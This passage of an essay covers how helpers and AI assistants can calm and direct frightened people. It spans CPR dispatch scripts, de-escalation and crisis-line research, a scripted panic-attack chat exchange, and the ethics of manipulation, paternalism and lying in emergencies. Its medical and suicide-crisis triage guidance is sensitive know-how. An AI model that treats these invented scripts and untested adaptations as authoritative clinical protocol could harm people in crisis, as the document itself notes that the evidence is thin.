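| "Okay. My hand's there." | "Put your other hand on top. Push hard and fast, and count out loud with me: one, two, three, four." | Simple words get her started, and the count sets the speed and shows that she is pushing. |
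| She counts, slowing down. | "A bit faster, with me: one, two, three, four. You're doing this well." | The helper corrects one thing, then encourages her. |
| She counts at the right speed. | "Let his chest come all the way up each time. I'm staying on the line." | The finer point comes once she has a rhythm, and she knows she is not alone. |

The line about ribs avoids promising her that she cannot hurt him. Dainty and colleagues note that autopsies of people who had a cardiac arrest have found broken ribs in as many as 30%, so that promise would be false. The risk of giving CPR to someone who does not need it seems low, because two studies of such patients found no injuries from it. This low risk justifies a firm instruction even though the helper cannot examine him.

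The helper would depart from this script if the caller gave it a reason to. If she said that he was wedged behind the table, the helper would next ask whether anyone nearby could help move him. If she said "he's dead", the helper would still normally go on to CPR. In one Copenhagen call that Alfsen and colleagues quote, the caller described the patient as "completely blue and completely dead", and the dispatcher told the caller to put the patient on his back and start CPR.

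A chat assistant that receives the same news in writing cannot send an ambulance, so its first line has to be "Call the emergency number now and put the phone on speaker." It should add one line on how to begin compressions, in case she cannot get through. After that, it should not ask her to type a reply, because she will need both hands.

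## Calming a frightened person

Dealing with immediate danger comes before calming the person. The helper in Case A spends almost no time calming the caller, because her husband needs chest compressions more urgently than she needs to feel better. Likewise, someone in a flat filling with smoke is in more danger after two minutes of slow breathing, even if they feel calmer.

Taking action can also calm a frightened person. In *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival*, a call-taker in Western Australia said that giving callers something to do shifts their attention away from the thought that a loved one is dying. This is one call-taker's impression, but it suggests that a helper can often calm someone and get them to act at the same time.

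Calming the person becomes the main task when the danger has passed, when there was none, or when the danger comes from acting hastily, as in Case C or a suicidal crisis.

### What helpers learn to do

Psychological first aid is basic practical and emotional support for people who have just been through something frightening. The World Health Organization's 2011 guide for field workers sums it up as "look, listen and link". The helper first looks for danger, urgent physical needs and people in severe distress. The helper then approaches a person, asks what they need, and listens without pressing them to describe what happened. Finally, the helper links the person to information, services and family.

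Disaster agencies widely recommend psychological first aid, but few controlled studies have tested it. In a randomised trial in Chilean emergency departments, one version reduced early symptoms of post-traumatic stress but did not prevent the disorder. Calming someone within minutes is a different goal, and there is hardly any direct evidence on it.

Emergency psychiatry has a more detailed protocol. *Verbal De-escalation of the Agitated Patient*, by Richmond, Berlin and colleagues, describes the ten domains of Project BETA, guidelines for treating agitated patients. Agitation is a restless, repetitive state with many possible causes, including fear. The last column of the table adapts each domain to software, but nobody has tested that adaptation.

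| Domain | What the clinician does | What an AI system could do |
|---|---|---|
| Respect personal space | Stays two arm's lengths away and leaves the exit clear | Let the person stop at any time; a robot should keep its distance |
| Do not be provocative | Keeps hands visible, avoids staring, never humiliates | Avoid blame and comments on the person's tone |
| Establish verbal contact | Is the only one to speak, and gives a name and role | State that it is an AI and what it can do |
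| Be concise | Uses short sentences and repeats them until the patient hears | Send one short message at a time |
| Identify wants and feelings | Asks what the patient hoped for, even if it is unavailable | Ask what the person needs most right now |
| Listen closely | Repeats the patient's point back to check it | Paraphrase in one sentence |
| Agree, or agree to disagree | Finds something true to agree with | Agree with the true part and leave the rest |
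| Set clear limits | States calmly what behaviour is unacceptable | State plainly what it will not help with |
| Offer choices and optimism | Offers realistic options and never promises what is unavailable | Offer two safe options and a realistic time frame |
| Debrief | Explains any forced treatment and plans for next time | Explain any alert it sent and help plan for next time |

The clinician listens, finds something to agree with, states a request, and listens again. This may take a dozen rounds, but the BETA group thinks it often works in under five minutes.

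Richmond and colleagues based the guidelines on their own consensus and a small literature, and that literature is still weak. *Verbal de-escalation techniques for the prevention and management of workplace violence* (Seiyad, Nimako and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies. Training often raised staff confidence, but it improved their performance in simulations less consistently. The review also found 31 citations among the studies, 12 of them to Richmond's BETA paper. Much of the apparent agreement in this field therefore comes from one group's opinion.

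Trials also tend to test several techniques together. In *Effectiveness of De-Escalation in Reducing Aggression and Coercion in Acute Psychiatric Units*, researchers randomly assigned whole hospitals to BETA-based training or usual care. The training covered verbal and non-verbal techniques, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the verbal ones.

Police negotiators learn the Behavioral Influence Stairway, a sequence the FBI developed that runs from active listening to empathy, rapport, influence and finally a change in behaviour. Active listening means paraphrasing, naming emotions, asking open questions and leaving pauses. The idea is that people reject suggestions from someone they don't yet trust, so a negotiator who proposes a solution too early has to start again. Support for the sequence comes mainly from experience and role-play, because researchers can't run randomised trials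 in real sieges. The sequence also takes time, and although delay usually helps in a siege, it could be fatal in Case A.

Crisis lines differ in how much they guide callers. *Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline* describes volunteers at Samaritans, a British listening service, as nondirective, meaning that they listen without steering the caller. The American 988 Lifeline expects its counsellors to connect with callers, work on problems with them, and assess and manage their safety.

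All of these approaches have the helper make contact, find out what the person needs and avoid false promises. They differ on how much to direct the person and whether to match the person's emotion. If a terrified patient keeps repeating "Don't hurt me", BETA clinicians answer "You're safe here" at the same fast pace, then gradually slow down. The dispatch trainer Darata wants call-takers to keep one tone throughout. No study compares the two methods. An AI system that speaks should probably keep a steady pace, because it may misjudge the person's emotion and a bad imitation of panic could be alarming.

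### What happened on monitored crisis calls

The best evidence on what helpers do comes from a study in which Brian Mishara and colleagues silently monitored calls to 14 crisis centres and analysed 1,431 of them. Observers recorded what the helper did and how the caller changed during the call.

Helpers often omitted basic steps. *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) reports that helpers never asked 723 of the callers about suicide. In the 474 calls where the subject had come up, helpers did not ask about the means 46% of the time. In 159 calls, the helper knew that the caller was considering suicide and had chosen a method, but helpers asked only 30 of these callers whether an attempt was already under way.

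These omissions are specific to suicide, but with any kind of fear, a helper could be so occupied with comforting someone that they never ask the question that would reveal the danger. Training does not reliably prevent this. SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* summarises a study in which counsellors who had taken a widely used suicide intervention course assessed risk no more fully than others and were no more likely to show empathy.

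Lifeline Research Foundation's *Summary of Research and Evaluation of Crisis Helplines* (2013) reports that by the end of monitored calls, 52% of callers seemed less confused and more decided, 49% less helpless and 40% more hopeful, while about one in ten seemed worse in some respect. Suicidal urgency was harder to reduce. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* cites a study by Mishara's group in which it fell in 16% of users, stayed the same in 76% and rose in 8%.

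Callers did better when the helper showed empathy and respect, and when the two worked on the problem together. A supportive style that included validating feelings, offering moral support and reframing the problem was most strongly associated with better outcomes. Active listening encouraged callers to cry but had no significant link to better outcomes.

That last result fits poorly with the negotiators' sequence, which starts with active listening. It doesn't refute the sequence, because helpers may listen longer to callers who are harder to help, but it suggests that reflecting someone's feelings back to them is not enough. Mishara and Daigle's earlier study of 617 calls, *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, points toward mixing directive and nondirective responses. When the helper was fairly directive overall, callers' depression eased more if a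 larger share of the helper's responses were nondirective.

Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal adults an average of 13 days after they had called one of 12 centres. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, at least a little. Still, 41% had had suicidal thoughts since the call.

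Callers also rated how their counsellor had behaved. The table shows how the odds of each outcome changed with each one-step rise in the rating.

| What the counsellor did | Call helped "a lot" rather than "a little" | Call stopped suicide "a lot" rather than "a little" | Suicidal thoughts since the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged and connected | × 2.09 | × 1.64 | × 0.76 |
| Solved problems together with the caller | × 1.73 | × 1.48 | × 0.87 |
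| Assessed and managed safety | × 1.55 | × 1.45 | × 0.87 |

The rows can't be ranked against one another because their rating scales have different numbers of steps. Few callers gave low ratings, so the researchers merged those ratings, which left four steps for engagement and eight for each of the others. All three behaviours were associated with all three outcomes, but a referral to mental health services was associated with none of them. Of the callers who had made a plan for a future crisis, 77% said that the call had helped a lot, compared with 59% of those without a plan.

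These figures probably make the service look better than it was. Counsellors invited callers to take part only at the end of a call, which excluded anyone who had hung up, and they did not invite callers who needed emergency services. Each caller also rated both the counsellor and the result, and those who felt better may have remembered the counsellor more kindly. This could also have biased the link with later suicidal thoughts, though less easily.

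For other kinds of fear, the most relevant evidence comes from callers who were in crisis but not suicidal. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (Kalafat, Gould and colleagues, 2007) assessed 1,617 of these callers and found that they were less distressed and less anxious by the end of the call. But the study had no comparison group, and acute fear usually fades by itself. A panic attack peaks within minutes, so almost anything a helper says five minutes in will seem to have worked fifteen minutes later. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* found that research on crisis lines consists largely of before-and-after comparisons, which have the same problem.

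In the same study, 52 of 801 callers whom the centres had classed as non-suicidal said at follow-up that they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called. Of these, 27 said they had told the crisis worker.

### Single techniques

Putting fear into words can reduce the body's response to it. Katharina Kircanski and colleagues had people who feared spiders approach a live tarantula, and asked some of them to describe their fear aloud as they approached. A week later, those people sweated less near a spider than people who had used other strategies, but they did not report feeling less afraid. An assistant has to guess what someone else is feeling, which the study did not test, so the safest approach is to reuse the person's own word. If they write "I'm terrified", the assistant can write "terrified" too, but it should not change "worried" to "terrified".

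**Slow breathing.** Frightened people often breathe too much, which lowers the carbon dioxide in their blood and can cause tingling and dizziness. They may take these sensations as more signs that something is wrong. Slower breathing can reverse this, but a series of deep breaths can keep it going, so asking for a gentle breath in and a longer breath out is better than saying "take a deep breath". Breathing exercises are not a treatment for panic disorder, in which attacks recur and the person fears the next one. When Norman Schmidt and colleagues added breathing training to cognitive behavioural therapy for the disorder, it brought no clear extra benefit.

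**Grounding** means directing attention to the surroundings, for example by feeling one's feet on the floor or naming things in the room. The World Health Organization's guide suggests it for people who feel unreal or disconnected. Clinicians use it widely, but there is little direct evidence that it works by itself during acute fear. It makes sense only in safe surroundings, since someone in a burning building needs to look for the exit.

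Richmond and colleagues recommend offering patients choices because this gives them back some control. Choosing between two options also puts little load on working memory, whereas an open question such as "What would help?" requires the person to think of the answers. The evidence is slight, since only three of the 36 studies that Seiyad and colleagues reviewed supported their category of offering choices or small comforts. Some choices are also less free than they sound. One BETA script asks patients whether they want medication by mouth or by injection when they can no longer refuse it. An assistant should offer only options that the person can decline.

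Telling someone to calm down doesn't tell them how to do it, and it implies that they are wrong to be upset. Researchers have not properly tested the phrase in emergencies, but a laboratory study provides related evidence. Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti gave people stressful arithmetic problems and responded to what they said about their feelings. Those whose feelings were dismissed became more upset and more physically aroused than those whose feelings were accepted. An instruction such as "Sit down and put both feet on the floor" is more useful than "calm down" because the person can follow it.

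### Reassurance, and why repeating it can backfire

Reassurance works best when it is true and specific. "An ambulance is on its way" gives the caller a fact, while "everything will be fine" is a promise the helper can't keep. Call-takers in Western Australia were not supposed to tell callers how far away the ambulance was, because the time can change. One of them thought this was unfair and wanted to give callers a realistic estimate, even if it was 30 minutes. A clinician in a hospital can usually say "you're safe here" honestly, but a chat assistant that cannot see the room has no basis for saying it.

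For people with panic disorder, even true reassurance can help keep the fear going. Someone notices a skipped heartbeat and thinks it means a heart attack. They ask for reassurance and feel better when they get it, but they credit the relief to the answer and never find out that the sensation would have passed anyway. When the doubt returns with the next skipped beat, they ask again because asking worked last time. Over time they become less able to tolerate the uncertainty without help.

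Paul Salkovskis and colleagues tested a closely related idea in a small experiment. Patients with panic disorder entered a situation they feared, and some gave up the precautions they normally took to keep themselves safe. These patients then believed less strongly that a catastrophe would happen, and felt less anxious, than those who kept their precautions. The experiment did not test reassurance specifically, but asking for reassurance serves the same function as the other precautions.

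Chat assistants could make this cycle much worse than a friend or doctor would, because an assistant will keep answering the same question long after a friend would tire of it. A better policy is to answer fully once and, if the person asks again, check whether anything has changed. If nothing has, the assistant can say so briefly and move on to what the person will do next. It still has to assess any new symptom afresh, because people with panic disorder also get physically ill.

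### Callers whom nobody can bring back

Some frightened people don't respond to anything the helper says. An Australian call-taker described such callers as "screamers", who "just don't listen or they don't stop because they're just that upset". She advised asking for another person and having the caller moved away or the door shut. Another call-taker tried to get the caller's name early so she could keep repeating it until the caller responded.

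Asking to speak to someone else is a good move because the patient's need is more urgent than the caller's. After two or three failed attempts to calm the caller, an AI system on an emergency line can say "Give the phone to someone else" in a loud, clear voice. Someone typing alone at night has nobody to give the phone to, so a chat assistant should suggest ringing a friend, a neighbour or a crisis line.

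Some people cannot respond to words at all. Seiyad and colleagues list severe agitation, intoxication, delirium and psychosis as conditions in which patients may be unable to process what a helper says. More empathy won't help in these cases. The person needs someone physically present.

Call-takers also need to check that calm callers are following instructions. According to one call-taker, people who ring about a cardiac arrest tend to be either out of control or very compliant. With the compliant ones, she listens for sounds that show they are doing what she asked.

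### A helper without a body

A person in the room can sit down, slow their movements and stay. Richmond and colleagues claim that about 90% of emotional information in spoken English comes from body language, especially tone of voice. They took this figure from a handbook on verbal self-defence, so it deserves little trust, but few clinicians would doubt that physical presence matters.

Crisis lines show that people can get help without anyone physically present. About 98% of the suicidal phone callers whom Gould's group interviewed said the call had helped. In earlier surveys that Gould and colleagues cite, the figure was nearly 90% for a text line and 67% for the Lifeline's chat service. The gap may have little to do with the medium, because the text line's figure included people who were not suicidal, and both written services used automated surveys rather than interviews.

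Skill in writing also seems to matter. Stanford News' *Stanford research could improve counseling on crisis help lines* describes a study of text conversations in which successful counsellors wrote more, paraphrased to check their understanding, and adapted their messages to the person. Texters also tended to take up topics that the counsellor had raised, such as the future. An AI system can use all of these techniques, although writing more is a bad idea when the person is at the peak of a panic attack.

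But the helpers on all these lines were human. Part of the comfort may come from knowing that another person has chosen to stay and listen, and it is unclear how much of this an AI system can provide. In Mishara's study, the supportive style included helpers talking about their own experiences, but an AI system has no fears of its own to share and would be lying if it wrote "I've had panic attacks too."

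Language models sounded caring before they were consistently helpful. In *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models*, Santos, Shah and colleagues (2026) sent single messages about suicide, violence, abuse and psychosis to six models from early 2025. Clinicians checked the replies for five behaviours. ChatGPT showed empathy in every reply but ranked second to last overall. When a user wrote that they were going to end the pain, it said it was sorry, said it could not offer the support they needed, and told them to talk to someone, but gave no phone number. Grok gave no specific resources in any reply, and four of the six models never invited the person to keep talking. Claude scored highest, averaging 0.88 out of 1.

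The evidence on these six models was thin, and newer models have since replaced them all. The individual scores the paper reports are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each may be based on as few as six replies. None of the messages concerned a panic attack or a medical emergency. The gap between sounding kind and being useful is still worth checking in any model. In Case B, for example, a reply could vividly describe how frightening a racing heart is but never ask about chest pain.

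Clinicians' advice on closing this gap is still mostly opinion. *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025) includes an interview with the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who wants chatbots to connect people with other people and to become more directive as distress rises. In an acute crisis, she wants them to focus on getting the person through the next ten minutes, which would suit other kinds of acute fear too. She also wants chatbots to repeat every time that they are machines. In a short exchange, once or twice is probably enough, because every extra sentence distracts from the instruction that matters.

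### Case B, line by line

In this invented exchange, the person is alone at night and has written to a chat assistant.

| What the person writes | What the assistant writes next | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "my heart is going crazy i think im dying" | "That sounds frightening. Do you have any pain, pressure or tightness in your chest?" | A few words acknowledge the fear, but the question about danger comes before any calming. |
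| "no just pounding and my hands are tingling" | "Have you fainted, or are you struggling to breathe?" | A yes to either would lead to the same action, so one question is enough. |
| "no. breathing fast" | "Has a doctor ever checked you for this same feeling?" | The answer affects how likely panic is, but it could wait until after the urgent questions. |
| "yes last month. heart was fine, she said panic attacks. it feels the same" | "Then this sounds like another one. I'm an AI and can't examine you, so call an ambulance if you get chest pain, faint or struggle to breathe." | The reassurance is specific and honest about its limits, and the person knows what would change it. |
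| "ok. im so scared" | "It's horrible to be this scared. It usually peaks within minutes, then eases." | The assistant reuses the person's word and gives a realistic time frame. |
| "what do i do" | "Would you rather slow your breathing, or look around and tell me what you can see?" | Both options are safe and easy to compare, and the person regains some control. |
| "breathing" | "Breathe in gently, then let it out more slowly than it came in. Do that five times and write 'done'." | This is one task with a clear end, and it avoids deep breaths. |
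| "done. bit better. but are you sure im not dying??" | "Has anything new started since you first wrote?" | The assistant checks the facts before deciding whether its answer still holds. |
| "no" | "Then my answer is the same. Is there someone you'd like to call?" | It doesn't repeat the whole reassurance, and it turns the person toward other people. |
| "my sister is up" | "Good, call her now. If the attacks keep coming, ask your doctor about therapy for panic. It works well for many people." | The conversation can end, and the person has a better long-term option than asking again tomorrow night. |

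If the person reports tightness in the chest, the assistant should reply "Call an ambulance now" and leave any help with breathing until they are waiting for it to arrive. If a doctor has never checked the person's symptoms, the assistant should not tell them that they are having a panic attack. It should tell them to phone for medical advice straight away, and it can help them slow their breathing while they wait for someone to answer.

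## Influence without manipulation when a person cannot deliberate

Much of what helps a frightened person act also gives them less to think about. "We're going to do CPR", for example, leaves a caller less to decide than "do you want to do CPR?" A fraudster also leaves people little to decide when he tells them to move their savings now and ask questions later.

Two plausible claims create the ethical problem: legitimate influence has to engage a person's reasoning, and a person in acute fear can barely reason. Together they imply that nobody may influence a frightened person, even by shouting a warning to someone in a burning building. But dropping the requirement to engage reasoning would leave no ethical distinction between an emergency call-taker's influence and a fraudster's.

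The claim about fear is exaggerated, because most frightened people can still reason to some degree. The claim about influence is ambiguous. It may mean that people must weigh the reasons before they act, or only that the influence should lead them toward what they have good reason to do, by a method that depends on those reasons being real. A helper often has no time to let people weigh reasons, but can still meet the second standard by telling them truthfully where the fire is.

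### A shouted "Get out!"

Suppose a warning system detects a fire in a block of flats and shouts "Get out!" at a man in his hallway. He runs without stopping to deliberate, and the designers chose the volume and tone because they make people move. The shout counts as manipulation under only some of the definitions philosophers have proposed, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys.

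Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Shouting "Get out!" is about as open as influence can be, so it isn't manipulation under this definition. But people notice guilt trips and nagging and still call them manipulative. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions. That fits a thief who shouts "Get out!" to empty a room, but not a teenager who openly nags for a phone.

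Under this definition, the shout is not manipulative but, awkwardly for call-takers, "we're going to do CPR" may be, because a caller is unlikely to notice how the wording influences them. One defence is that the call-taker has to phrase the request somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of defence with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He cannot avoid bumping into people, but it would still be wrong for him to bump a rival for a job out of the door. A better defence is that the facts already show CPR is needed, and the caller can still refuse.

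Another idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal messages as people imagine them, which produce behaviour without any thought. It excludes the shout, because the man in the hallway understands the words and could stay, but it also excludes almost everything else. A looser reading covers any influence other than rational argument, which includes the shout but also graphic pictures of what happens to people who text while driving. In Massimo Renzo's more careful version, manipulators deliberately interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. The shout is not manipulation in this sense, because the man has an excellent reason to leave and the shout helps him respond to it.

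A third group of philosophers defines manipulation as inducing faulty attitudes. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. In his view, manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of these standards. Shouting at a man to get out of a burning building isn't manipulation, because fear suits the situation and the exit deserves his attention. A landlord who plays a recording of that shout to get rid of tenants when there is no fire is manipulating them, because he is trying to cause a false belief and unwarranted fear.

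| What the helper shouts or says | Hidden influence? | Bypasses reason? | Induces a faulty attitude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Get out!" in a real fire | No | Only on the loose reading | No |
| "Get out!" with no fire, to empty the building | Yes, if hiding the motive is enough | Only on the loose reading | Yes, false belief and needless fear |
| "If you loved him, you'd push harder" | No | Only on the loose reading | Yes, undeserved guilt |

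The faulty-attitudes definition separates these cases best. It also suits emergencies, because a helper can check whether there is a fire much more easily than whether an influence has bypassed someone's reason. But it has trouble with open pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug only because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The patient may believe nothing false. A shouted order is also pressure, but the danger of staying comes from the fire. A call-taker who threatened to hang up on a disobedient caller would be much closer to the doctor's case, because the call-taker would be adding a penalty of their own.

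Philosophers disagree about whether an honest false alarm can be manipulative. Some judge manipulation by what the influencer believes and would excuse the mistake, while others judge it by the facts. It is unclear how to apply either standard to an automated system, which may have no beliefs or intentions in the ordinary sense. It is easier to apply Michael Klenk's proposal that manipulators disregard whether their method reveals reasons to the person they influence. On this view, a company that picks whichever evacuation message gets people to leave fastest, without asking whether the message is true, has built a manipulative system even if the company meant well.

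Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. In one standard counterexample, an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Philosophers disagree about whether justified manipulation is still wrong in some respect. If it is, a helper who manipulates someone to save them should have looked for another way first and owes them an explanation later. An AI system should assume it is, because an honest alternative usually exists and takes no longer to say.

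### The argument for directing people

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks the official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river.

Applied to fear, the argument runs as follows:

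1. The person has an aim, such as staying alive, which their present course would defeat.
2. They do not know this, or fear keeps them from taking it in.
3. There is no time to explain.
4. The helper's interference is slight and ends once the person can decide for themselves.
5. The helper may therefore direct them without overriding their will.

Each premise can be false. Someone may not want to be saved, or may have gone back into the building for a child. They may know about the danger and have decided to accept it. There may be plenty of time, as in Case C, where only the fraudster claims the matter is urgent.

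Mill thought that if the bridge was unsafe but not certain to collapse, bystanders should warn the man and let him choose, because only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. He made exceptions for children, the delirious, and anyone too agitated to reflect fully. Acute fear can have this effect, and Mill would then let a helper turn a terrified man back from a risky bridge that a calm man would be free to cross.

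Joel Feinberg developed this into soft paternalism. It allows interference with a choice that endangers only the chooser, but only if the choice is substantially involuntary, for example because of ignorance or panic. It also allows a brief interference to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism also overrides informed, voluntary choices for the person's own good, which the case for directing frightened people does not require.

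Emergency medicine already follows similar principles. Doctors may generally treat patients who cannot consent if the treatment is urgent, nobody with authority to decide is available in time, and there is no known refusal. British guidance adds that the treatment should restrict the patient's later choices as little as possible. The patient has not consented to anything, although people often call this presumed consent. The doctor relies on what most people would want, but must take account of any evidence that this patient wants something else and act on that instead.

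The argument has an important gap in Case A. The chest compressions are for the husband's benefit, so paternalism toward the caller cannot justify making her do them. But she rang for help and wants him to live, and the call-taker can rely on that instead. If she stops because her own chest hurts, the call-taker should treat the pain as a reason to find someone else, not as a symptom of fear.

Deceiving people also needs much more justification than directing them. Mill's official grabs the man but tells him nothing false. To justify a lie, the helper would have to assume that the person wants to be safe and would agree to be deceived for the sake of safety. The first assumption is nearly always right, but many people would not agree to be deceived.

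Speaking to a person needs less justification than gripping them, as the official does, because the person can ignore a voice. A robot that blocked a corridor would need about as much justification as the official.

### Who judges, and for how long

The most obvious danger is that a helper will judge people incapable of deliberating whenever they disagree with it. The helper has a stake in that judgment and often bases it on only a few words. Fraudsters also tell people that there is no time to think. Even worry about manipulation can become an excuse for control, since anyone who dislikes another person's choice can claim that someone manipulated them into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sarah Skwire, who raised this complaint about economists' criticism of ordinary consumers.

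In the English case *Re MB* (1997), a pregnant woman agreed to a caesarean but refused the anaesthetic because she was terrified of needles. The Court of Appeal found that her fear had temporarily taken away her capacity to decide, but it also warned that fear of an operation can be a rational reason to refuse it. A frightened person's capacity therefore depends on whether they can still use the relevant information.

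The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that adults have capacity. The test is whether the person can understand the information relevant to a particular decision, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. A chat assistant cannot properly assess capacity, but it can adopt the presumption and consider each decision separately. A sobbing caller who is asked to start CPR and says "he has a do-not-resuscitate order, it's on the fridge" has understood the request and given a good reason to refuse it. Someone who only screams has not yet shown whether they can decide, so the helper should keep directing them and listening for a reason to stop.

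Permission to direct someone also needs an end point that depends on the danger and that anyone can check. "Until she is outside" is a better limit than "until she is calm", because confusion can last for days after a disaster and the helper decides what counts as calm. A system that has just guided someone out of a building has no special authority over where they spend the night.

Holding back can also be a mistake. Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as a vice of too much influence, and she considers too little influence a vice too, as when a host fails to stop a drunk guest from driving home. An assistant that answers "it's your decision" to someone in a smoke-filled room makes the same kind of mistake.

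### Gratitude and better tests

A person's later gratitude is a natural but unreliable test of whether the helper acted well. The man pulled off the bridge will presumably be grateful, but people judge largely by how things turned out, and those who died because of bad directions cannot object. Skilled manipulators also earn gratitude, much as Iago keeps Othello's trust almost to the end of the play.

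The test works better when applied to the method instead of the result. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's description of the values it wants its model Claude to have, treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects them to be upset on finding out. Iago fails this test, while a call-taker could explain every word of "lay him flat on his back so we can help him" without embarrassment.

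The test should also include people who turned out not to be in danger. Someone who leaves a building because of an honest but mistaken alarm may be annoyed and still want the alarm to work that way. If the system had told them that their daughter was waiting outside when it had no information about where she was, they would not want it to work that way, even if there had been a fire.

An AI system can rule out a method of influence because people would resent it, but its confidence that someone will thank it later is only a prediction and does not justify much. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the current version of OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Under the quoted passage, a model may raise considerations that a user would care about on reflection, but it should not treat its forecast of their conclusion as "a decision the user has already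 made."

A helper can check other things on the spot, most importantly whether its words are true, including what they imply. Next, it can check whether any emotion it appeals to fits the facts. Askell and Carlsmith allow appeals to emotion that are "accurate and relevant". If there is smoke on the stairs, an appeal to fear of the smoke is both. An appeal to fear of looking foolish would be irrelevant, even if it got the person moving.

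An AI system should urge a person to act only as forcefully as the danger and the evidence for it warrant. If it is unsure, it should prefer steps that the person can undo. People can go back into a building after a false alarm, but they often cannot recover a bank transfer. Some emergencies offer no fully reversible option. CPR may break ribs, but the harm from withholding it when the heart has stopped cannot be undone either.

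The AI system should return control to the person and explain what it did as soon as they can listen. It might say, "I kept telling you to leave because the alarm showed smoke on your floor. It turned out to be a fault." This explanation lets the person object. It also makes any later approval meaningful, because people cannot approve of a method they never learned about.

### Hard cases

Helpers are often tempted to say "Help is on the way" before anyone has confirmed it. The phrase is calming, but a caller who believes an ambulance is coming may not ask a neighbour to fetch a defibrillator or drive them to hospital. "I've asked for an ambulance and I'm waiting for them to confirm" is true and nearly as short. A chat assistant that cannot contact anyone must make that clear, since the person may otherwise wait for help that nobody has requested. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*,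 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec in August 2026, and being unable to send help is one of the most important limits in an emergency.

Telling a caller who is giving chest compressions "You're doing well" is harmless if the AI system can hear her counting at the right speed, but if it can't hear anything, the praise may keep her pushing in the wrong place. "Keep going, and count out loud so I can hear you" encourages her just as much and lets the system check her speed.

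Concealing a death is a harder case. During CPR, the helper usually doesn't know whether the patient can still survive. If the caller asks, "Is he dead?", an honest answer is "I can't tell from here. Keep pushing, this is his best chance." If the helper learns that resuscitation is hopeless, the caller no longer has a reason to keep pushing, so a lie would not help the patient.

Suppose a woman leading her daughter down a smoky stairwell asks an AI system about her son, and firefighters have just told the system that he is dead. The truth might stop her and her daughter on the stairs. The system can say, "Get her outside. I'll tell you what I know when you're both out." Askell and Carlsmith distinguish a weak duty to share information from a much stronger duty not to deceive, and a two-minute delay is compatible with both. But if she asks again whether he is alive, she may infer from a refusal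 to answer that he is dead. The system should still repeat the instruction and avoid saying "he's fine", even though this could fail to get them out where the lie would have worked. Once she is outside, somebody has to tell her, preferably a person who is with her.

Mentioning a child, like mentioning smoke, can be legitimate when it directs the caller's fear toward something true that the caller can act on, as in "Your daughter is coughing. Take her to the window." "Do you want her to die because of you?" adds guilt but no information. In a suicidal crisis, even a gentle mention of someone's children can do harm, because some suicidal people believe their family would be better off without them, so it is safer to ask who matters to them than to say that someone needs them.

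A frightened caller may also mistake an AI system for a person and be comforted by that. Askell and Carlsmith do not let companies that build on Claude instruct it to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The case is harder when a caller never asks but says, "Thank God, a real person." Her mistake matters because she may assume that the system can see what a human would see or has already told a colleague. The system can correct her briefly by saying, "I'm an AI, and I'm staying on the line. Is he breathing normally?" Some callers may hang up when they hear this, which is a good reason to follow the disclosure immediately with the next question instead of a long explanation.

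### A lie that would save a life

The strongest case for lying involves someone who will not move. A man is frozen in a corridor that is filling with smoke. He has ignored every true instruction, but the helper thinks he would walk toward a firefighter. The corridor has an exit but no firefighter. Telling him "There's a firefighter at the end of the corridor. Walk to him" might save his life, and he would probably forgive the lie. If the lie would certainly work and nothing else would, only a very strict view of honesty, such as Kant's, would condemn it. Because he cannot exercise his autonomy, respecting it is a weak reason to let him suffocate.

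Real helpers cannot know that a fourth honest attempt would fail, or that the lie will succeed. People also make plans based on what they hear, so the man may wait at the end of the corridor for the firefighter, or shout for him and breathe in more smoke.

The more general objection is that people may stop following a helper's true instructions if they know it sometimes lies. Suppose a lie would help in 20 of 1,000 emergencies and would save a life in a quarter of those, or five in all. In the other 980, people need to follow true instructions. If knowing that the helper lies makes one percentage point fewer of them do so, about ten people disobey good advice. If half of those people die as a result, the policy of lying has caused as many deaths as it prevented. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small loss of trust can cancel the benefit.

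Allowing an AI system to lie only in emergencies would still undermine trust in it. People who knew about the policy would have reason to doubt the system exactly when a life was at stake. If it told them that the left staircase was clear, they would know that it might say so even if the staircase were blocked.

An AI developer can't reasonably hope that a lie will go undiscovered, as a human call-taker who lies once can, because the same model talks to millions of people, who keep transcripts. Askell and Carlsmith make this point when they describe Claude as in an "unusually repeated game", where a lie that seems justified locally can damage trust in everything it says afterwards. They also suggest that Claude choose its response as a policy for everyone who might plausibly send the same message. A secret policy of lying would avoid the loss of trust for a while, but it would fail their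 test of whether Claude could comfortably disclose what it was doing.

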